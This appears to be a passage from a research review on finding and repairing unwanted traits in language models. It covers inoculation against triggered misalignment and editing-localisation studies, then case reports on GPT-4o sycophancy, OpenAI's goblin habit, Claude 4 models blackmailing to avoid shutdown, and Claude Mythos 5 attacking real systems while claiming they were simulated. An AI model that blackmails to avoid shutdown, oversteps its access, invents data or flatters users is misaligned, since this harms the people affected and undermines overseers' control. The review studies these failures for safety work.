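The general prompt was much less effective when the misbehaviour depended on a trigger. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure examples containing a special token with 6,000 secure ones without it. Telling the model that it was evil did little to stop the token from causing misaligned answers. Telling it that it was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" worked, so the developer had to know that a trigger existed but did not have to specify it.

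How much general ability a model loses depends on the data. Wichers and colleagues also used inoculation prompts on clean data, without the unwanted behaviour, and found no significant loss on the main tasks. On a separate instruction-following test, a model trained on code did as well as before, while one trained on Reddit replies did worse. Tan and colleagues found no significant loss in general instruction-following for their inoculated models.

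The two methods differ more when a model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model that was already strongly evil and trained it further on malicious data. Compared with undefended training, preventative steering lowered the score by 61 points, while inoculation with their set of prompts lowered it by only 0.7. For a moderately evil model, steering lowered the score by 28.2 points and a single fixed prompt lowered it by 4.8. A developer who discovers a trait after training therefore has more reason to try steering, but a prompt may be enough to prevent the trait in the next run.

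### Traits that return in certain contexts

A model can pass ordinary tests after inoculation and still have the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models sometimes misbehave when the context resembles their training. It reports the same problem with two fixes that used generic good data: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, and fine-tuning afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless responses. All three methods reduced misalignment on standard tests, but a trigger could still bring it out.

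Riché and colleagues found that even a negated instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring the trait back. Harmless prompts that shared keywords or sentence structure with the training prompt could also do this. A developer who relies on inoculation therefore needs to test prompts like these, but can't expect to list every trigger.

Their alternative, an inoculation adapter, puts the unwanted trait into a small set of extra parameters. The developer first trains a LoRA adapter on examples of that trait alone, which can come from unrelated data. The developer then keeps this adapter fixed while training a second one on the actual task, and discards the first afterwards. Riché and colleagues found no triggers created by the basic version of this method in the three settings they checked for them, although it preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation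 prompting did.

They also tested whether the adapter needed to contain the right trait. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as no defence. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in several settings, but suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the correct adapter did. The benefit therefore depended mainly on what the adapter had learned.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

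Many attempts to edit language models rely on a different kind of diagnosis, which looks for where the network stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that is the best place to edit, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

To locate a fact, they used *causal tracing*. They added noise to the representation of the subject, for instance the Space Needle, until the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

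$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Next, they used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured success as the rise in that answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. They repeated this at different layers and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in success that other measurements could explain.

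The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). A developer would have done better to edit the same good layer every time than to look for the layer where each fact was stored.

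One objection is that ROME left little variation for tracing to explain, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. This makes the result much harder to dismiss, at least for short factual statements in models of this size.

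They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place may override what other layers contribute. They still see some use in tracing because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and edits based on that token work better on average than edits based on others. Knowing the relevant position in the text may therefore have helped, even though knowing the layer did not.

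### Later tests of localisation

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later extended the result beyond facts by examining attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. An earlier study had used linear probes to find 16 heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads made a 7-billion-parameter model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads was much less effective.

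Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these better edits, random heads often did as well as the 16 chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as editing all the heads. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing the full model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The original comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the simple edits suited them, so a random control can mislead if its edits are poor.

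*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) rules out another explanation, that the method for finding the storage location was wrong. It planted facts in either the original weights of Qwen2.5-7B or an added LoRA adapter, and its locator distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. But training an adapter was the better way to make the model forget the fact for 35 of 36 targets. The storage location matched the better place to intervene for only 17, so always training an adapter would have been the right choice far more often than following an accurate diagnosis.

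Locations may also change as training continues, so one that was useful for an immediate edit may be a poor guide to a long fine-tuning run. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against using a fixed map of a model's components to guide later training.

### Predicting what training will do

A developer can also use internal features to predict an unwanted trait before training begins. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried this with Dolci, a public dataset of paired responses in which one response in each pair is marked as preferred. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that appeared more often in the preferred responses, then grouped the pairs by topic. If $u_i$ measures how much more a feature appears in the preferred response of pair $i$, their score for a topic $B$ is

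$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{i\in B}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin B}[u_i]$$

Subtracting the average outside the topic corrects for general differences, such as preferred responses being longer. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared the predicted changes in its features with the actual ones. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9. A second version, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58, partly because many of those kinds were rare. The analysis also showed that some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model became less safe after training.

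Bhalla and colleagues used such diagnoses to change what the model learned. For unwanted formatting, such as emojis and bold text, one method was to subtract a feature's score from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures the formatting in response $y$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This and removing the affected tokens from training were the most consistent ways of returning formatting to its earlier level, and they generally preserved accuracy on other tasks. The results depended strongly on how the researchers measured the feature. Removing tokens worked less well for broad traits, such as cheerfulness, that aren't confined to a few words. These comparisons help a developer choose how to act on a diagnosis, but don't measure how much the diagnosis itself contributed.

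Grant and colleagues came closer to testing that. Before fine-tuning, they added a persona vector and measured whether the gradients would push the model towards or away from a trait. The measurements predicted that the evil vector would also protect against sycophancy, but that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. At a high steering strength, the evil vector lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The check is not fully reliable. It predicted that a vector meant to prevent made-up facts would give strong protection, but the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

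The best evidence that an internal diagnosis can guide a fix comes from methods that identify the unwanted trait. Vectors, prompts and adapters all worked better with the right trait than with a random substitute, and usually better than with a wrong one. Researchers have not shown a comparable benefit from finding the layer or head where a model stores something. In most of the trait experiments, however, the researchers had chosen the unwanted trait themselves, and they compared right diagnoses with wrong ones, not with an equal effort spent on generic data. A developer who can collect balanced examples may not need an internal fix, since balanced data gave the highest worst-group accuracy in the biographies experiment.

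## Case reports from deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used small models, planted causes or short fine-tuning runs, which let researchers train a model several times and compare the results. Companies with large commercial models face failures that nobody planted, in models too expensive to retrain for every question. Some publish accounts of how they looked for the cause. Like a medical case report, such an account can show that a failure occurs outside the laboratory and reveal a route from cause to symptom that nobody had thought to test. It is much weaker evidence of how much the diagnosis helped, because the company wants first to end the problem and often changes several things at once.

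### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI explained the failure twice. In a brief post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted this passage on his blog, called the post "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025). A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that went into the same update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes involving memory and fresher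 data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 2 points below a frank one. Adding a thumbs-up reward raises the flattering answer's relative score by 1.5 points, and another change raises it by 1 point. The frank answer still wins by 0.5 points with only the thumbs-up reward, and by 1 point with only the other change. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.5 points, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would have approved them both.

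OpenAI's evidence for its explanation is thin. It notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect. Its release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, so separate tests of each change could have missed a small increase from any one of them. The rollback tests whether the update as a whole was responsible, but it removed every change together, and OpenAI gives no rate of sycophantic answers before or after. Testing the effect of the thumbs-up reward would require a comparison with a model trained with everything else in the update, which OpenAI does not provide.

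Outsiders have little other evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, citing the company's admission that it had not tested for sycophancy. Later press coverage also doesn't settle whether the longer-term remedies worked. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* described OpenAI as still working on the problem.

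### OpenAI's goblins

The goblin case has better evidence, because the symptom is a word that anyone can count. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but use of both words rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

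The "goblin" mentions might have come from an internet fashion the model had picked up, or from the "Nerdy" personality, a ChatGPT option that instructed the model to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. An internet fashion should have been spread more evenly. But the instructions alone could have produced this concentration, so it doesn't show that training was the cause.

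OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to audit the rewards, and found that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets. The audit compared answers to the same task, so the result can't be explained by certain subjects attracting both goblins and high scores. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways and scored higher for that reason. A counterfactual probe could test this by replacing the goblin with a plainer metaphor and scoring the answer again, but OpenAI doesn't report one. A later search of the fine-tuning data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which suggests that the reward may have favoured whimsy in general. If so, filtering out particular words could fail to prevent other verbal tics.

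The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. A hypothetical example is a rise from 2% to 6% with the instructions and from 0.02% to 0.06% without them. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the behaviour transferred between conditions. The same parameters produce the answers in both, so making a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other.

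A second reward that favoured creatures in both conditions would also produce a parallel rise. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to train from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still increased. Outside researchers can study the habit by deliberately fine-tuning a model to have it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned habits carry over to other contexts, includes a dataset of answers that all mention goblins. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote them in response to ordinary questions from Tülu 3's data, after being given part of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions and told to always include a goblin. Fine-tuning on such a dataset can show how a habit spreads, but it doesn't test the reward's effect.

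OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This higher rate is the best evidence in the case that the habit no longer depended on the personality's instructions. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and by then the habit had entered the fine-tuning data. Timing matters because finding the cause does not repair a model that has already learned from the faulty data.

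For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in Willison, 2026). The instruction hides the habit without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references back. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. The filtering needed care because most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

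There appears to be no published count of creature words for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or later models that would show whether the fix held. Casual testing is a poor substitute, because a few prompts could easily produce no goblins whether or not the fix had worked. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to mention goblins in simple chats, with and without the Codex instruction, even though LM Arena, a website where people compare models, had found the phenomenon in its own traffic.

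OpenAI could find out which of its two main measures had worked by comparing four short training runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and keeping or filtering out the creature examples. If filtering alone ended the habit, tracing the habit to the reward would have contributed little to the immediate repair, because OpenAI could have found the examples with a word search without knowing where the words came from. Tracing the cause might still prevent the habit from returning in the next round of reinforcement learning.

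### Blackmail in tests of Claude 4

Anthropic's investigation of blackmail went further, because its researchers trained experimental models to test their explanations. In 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Training intended to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
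- The behaviour had generalised badly from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chats, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act on its own. In this unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, including those in science fiction.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, which makes this a case of missing coverage. One piece of evidence came from a counterfactual probe that changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that the model was drawing on a general picture of AIs instead of the character it had learned in safety training. However, it still misbehaved often under its own name.

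They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary chat data. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved less than one trained only on the chat data. This shows that expectations from pretraining-style text can influence the behaviour. Because the control was trained without any stories, the comparison doesn't show whether other fiction would have had the same effect.

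The case against the other two explanations rests partly on reinforcement learning runs in which alignment improved. If rewards had been teaching the misbehaviour, more training should have made it worse. Because those runs used a smaller model and only tasks aimed at harmlessness, they provide reasonable evidence against the first explanation but little evidence about the second. To test the second, the researchers would need to run the capabilities training without the safety training and measure the misbehaviour throughout.

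Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways to fill the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with well-behaved answers | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
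| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, a language model removed every example in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in nearly the right situation had only a modest effect. For the third row, the researchers generated the answers with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. In the resulting answers, the assistant discussed why the harmful action would be wrong instead of only avoiding it. The 3% comes from the best of several such instructions, so it probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

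In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools. This small dataset did as well as the 85-million-token set, and the model trained on it did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants its models to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%, not much below where it started. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the questions, raised the rate only to 2%.

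These results don't fit the simplest version of the diagnosis, that the model only lacked examples in which it acts on its own. In that case, the test-like scenarios should have helped most and chats about other people's dilemmas little. Kutasov and colleagues argue that the model needed to learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. Another possibility is that carefully rewritten answers improve a model whatever their topic.

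No run in the study distinguishes between these explanations. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the differences. But all the datasets concerned ethical conduct. A matched control would use 3 million tokens of everyday requests, with answers rewritten against the constitution in the same way. If that also brought the rate close to 1%, the diagnosis would have contributed little to the improvement.

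A reinforcement learning experiment comes closer to isolating the gap. The researchers kept the users' requests from existing safety tasks but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were of no use for those requests. Models trained on a mixture that included these modified tasks improved slightly faster on the three tests than models trained on the originals alone. This is the best-controlled evidence for the diagnosis, and it shows a much smaller benefit than the table does.

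In another set of runs, training on documents about the constitution together with stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed AI characters setting healthy boundaries and staying calm, because the researchers thought that good "mental health" might generalise. They concede that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough to produce this reduction.

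Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios. Measuring only blackmail would have made the narrower fix look like a complete success. Opus 4.5 also scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but Anthropic had by then combined several of these methods with other improvements to its data and rewards, so the score can't be attributed to any one change.

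### Biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic later found that a remedy can work even when the search for a cause fails. A misconfiguration had connected a security exercise to the real internet, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while maintaining in its written reasoning that they were simulated. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. As part of its 2026 assessment of the incident, Anthropic searched for the cause in training.

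The researchers wrote 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, ran each five times and had a model grade the severity from 1 to 10, where 1 was best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. That was worse than its successors but better than most of the older models, so the test doesn't explain why the incident involving Mythos 5 was so severe.

One suspicion was that reinforcement learning had rewarded the habit. Milder forms did occur in training. For instance, the model's reasoning would treat a rule as unimportant because the automatic tests wouldn't check it. But the share of Mythos 5's training episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end, whereas a rewarded habit would normally become more common. This decline is evidence against a strong, general incentive, though rewards in a few faulty tasks could still have taught the habit while the overall rate fell.

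Anthropic also looked for cases in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that its surroundings were simulated. These cases were concentrated in tasks where the model operates websites or other software. Some of those tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution, and the model would guess passwords or invent data to complete them. The websites were in fact fake, but the model might have learned to assume the same elsewhere. The table compares how common these excuses were in such tasks near the end of training with the average score for biased reasoning.

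| Model | "Simulated" excuses in these tasks | Biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.074% | 4.5 to 4.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.081% | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.14% | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.21% | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.022% | 1.6 |

Opus 5 made these excuses more often than Mythos 5 but scored far better on the test. Early in training, however, Mythos 5's rate had been much higher, at 0.65%. The comparison is also rough because the models trained on different mixtures of tasks. To test the suspicion properly, Anthropic would need to repeat the training without the faulty tasks.

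Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on a few tasks it had developed to teach the model to respect limits. In one such task, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. The second version was trained without these tasks and with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and its slightly worse alignment results were within the usual variation between runs.

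A later experiment started from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, where the average score for biased reasoning was 5.2. The released model, which had continued from that point, reached 4.1. Another run from the same point, with a wider range of alignment tasks, reached 2.8. The shared checkpoint rules out many possible differences between the models and allows the improvement to be divided as in the earlier matched comparisons. The score fell by 2.4 points in the new run and by 1.1 in the released model, leaving 1.3 points for whatever differed between the runs.

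The alignment tasks are the most likely cause of those 1.3 points, but the penalty on questions is another possible cause. Penalising a model for asking whether a target is real could train it to assume the answer instead. Unless the run with more alignment tasks had the same penalty, the comparison can't separate the two causes. The comparison also includes only one run of each kind, and the scenarios came from the same auditing tool Anthropic used to study the incident.

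Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the alignment tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it does not claim to have found the root cause. The tasks may have supplied something that was missing or counteracted a habit that came from elsewhere. A developer who needs a safer model soon can use the remedy in either case, but would need to know the source of the behaviour to decide which tasks to stop using.

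### A customer-service model that replays its failures

Each case so far concerns one failure serious or strange enough to justify a long investigation. CARE, a system for a food-delivery service in seven regions, instead makes diagnosis a routine part of training. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (*CARE*, 2026) describe how they used it to replace a GPT-5.4 customer-service agent with their own 31-billion-parameter model.

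An outside model inspects conversations continuously, and a separate reviewer checks the suspected failures. Before a confirmed failure can influence training, the system has to attribute it to the model, its written procedures, a tool or other software, the inspection itself, or a technical fault such as a timeout. Where feasible, the system replays the conversation several times, changing only the model, the procedures or the tools each time. For example, if the agent quotes the wrong refund and the error disappears with a repaired refund tool, the tool needs fixing, and training the model on this case would only teach it to work around the fault. If the system can't isolate a single cause, it records the cause as mixed or unknown.

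When the model is at fault, the system finds the model's first wrong decision and has another model write the smallest correction that the information available at that moment supports. For example, if a tool returned only "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared, the correction removes that claim. It can't add details that emerged later. During training, a frozen copy of the model receives the diagnosis and the correction, while the model being trained receives only the original conversation. The model being trained writes its own answer and learns to match the probabilities that the frozen copy assigns to each token.

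The table shows the model's results over five rounds. The first two columns of results come from 559 simulated cases. A case counts as bad if it has a confirmed failure at any point in the conversation, even if the task was completed. The last column compares customers' ratings for the model with those for GPT-5.4 during the same weeks.

| Version | Bad cases | Tasks completed | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
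|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 6.42% | 93.0% | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | −8.0 |
| Round 2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | +1.7 |

Bad cases fell from about 36 of the 559 to 11 (about 2%), well below GPT-5.4's rate of 4.60%, although GPT-5.4 completed more tasks (96.8%). The final satisfaction figure isn't statistically different from zero, so customers rated the two about equally. The same inspection procedure was used to produce the training data and to count the bad cases, so some of the fall could come from the model learning that procedure's standards. Customers never saw those standards, so their ratings are still useful evidence.

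The engineers also repaired the software around the model between rounds. They applied each repair to GPT-5.4 at the same time, so the satisfaction column largely controls for these changes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the trend across versions to the model's training alone.

They compared ways of learning from the diagnosed failures, using the same 280 corrections and the same training budget. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the corrections made the model emit tool calls continuously. A method that trains the model to prefer each correction to the original mistake taught it to hand customers to a human immediately. The resulting model completed only 15.1% of tasks, but its bad-case rate was 1.88% because it made few decisions that could be wrong. Retraining can therefore fail even with correct diagnoses if the training method is unsuitable, and a fall in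 the rate of diagnosed failures can conceal the loss of other abilities.

This comparison tests the training method but doesn't measure the value of the diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the system assigns the right cause. To measure what the replays contribute, they could train one copy on corrections from failures that the system attributes to the model, and another on the same number of corrections from all confirmed failures, whatever their cause. If the second copy performed as well, the sorting would matter less for training, though engineers could still use it to decide which tools to repair.

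### How publication affects the record

Companies choose which investigations to publish, and they have good reasons to favour those with a clear cause and a successful fix. This can make diagnosis look more reliable than it is, even if every published account is accurate. For example, a company might investigate 100 failures and find a working fix for 30. If it publishes 20 of those investigations and 5 of the other 70, readers see a success rate of 80% instead of 30%.

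The Mythos 5 analysis is a partial exception, since Anthropic reported that it had found no definitive cause and admitted to a mistake in training. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, describes a policy that OpenAI announced in September 2026 together with six incidents, among them a made-up citation and an attempt to use an exposed password-like key. OpenAI says it will publish such reports whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour. That should reduce the bias towards solved cases, although the company still decides which behaviour to report.

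Selection can also happen after a fix, when a company picks the measurements that make the fix look successful or stops measuring. A company could guard against this by announcing in advance what it will count and when. For the goblins, it could promise to publish the number of creature words per million responses for its next two models, whatever the result.
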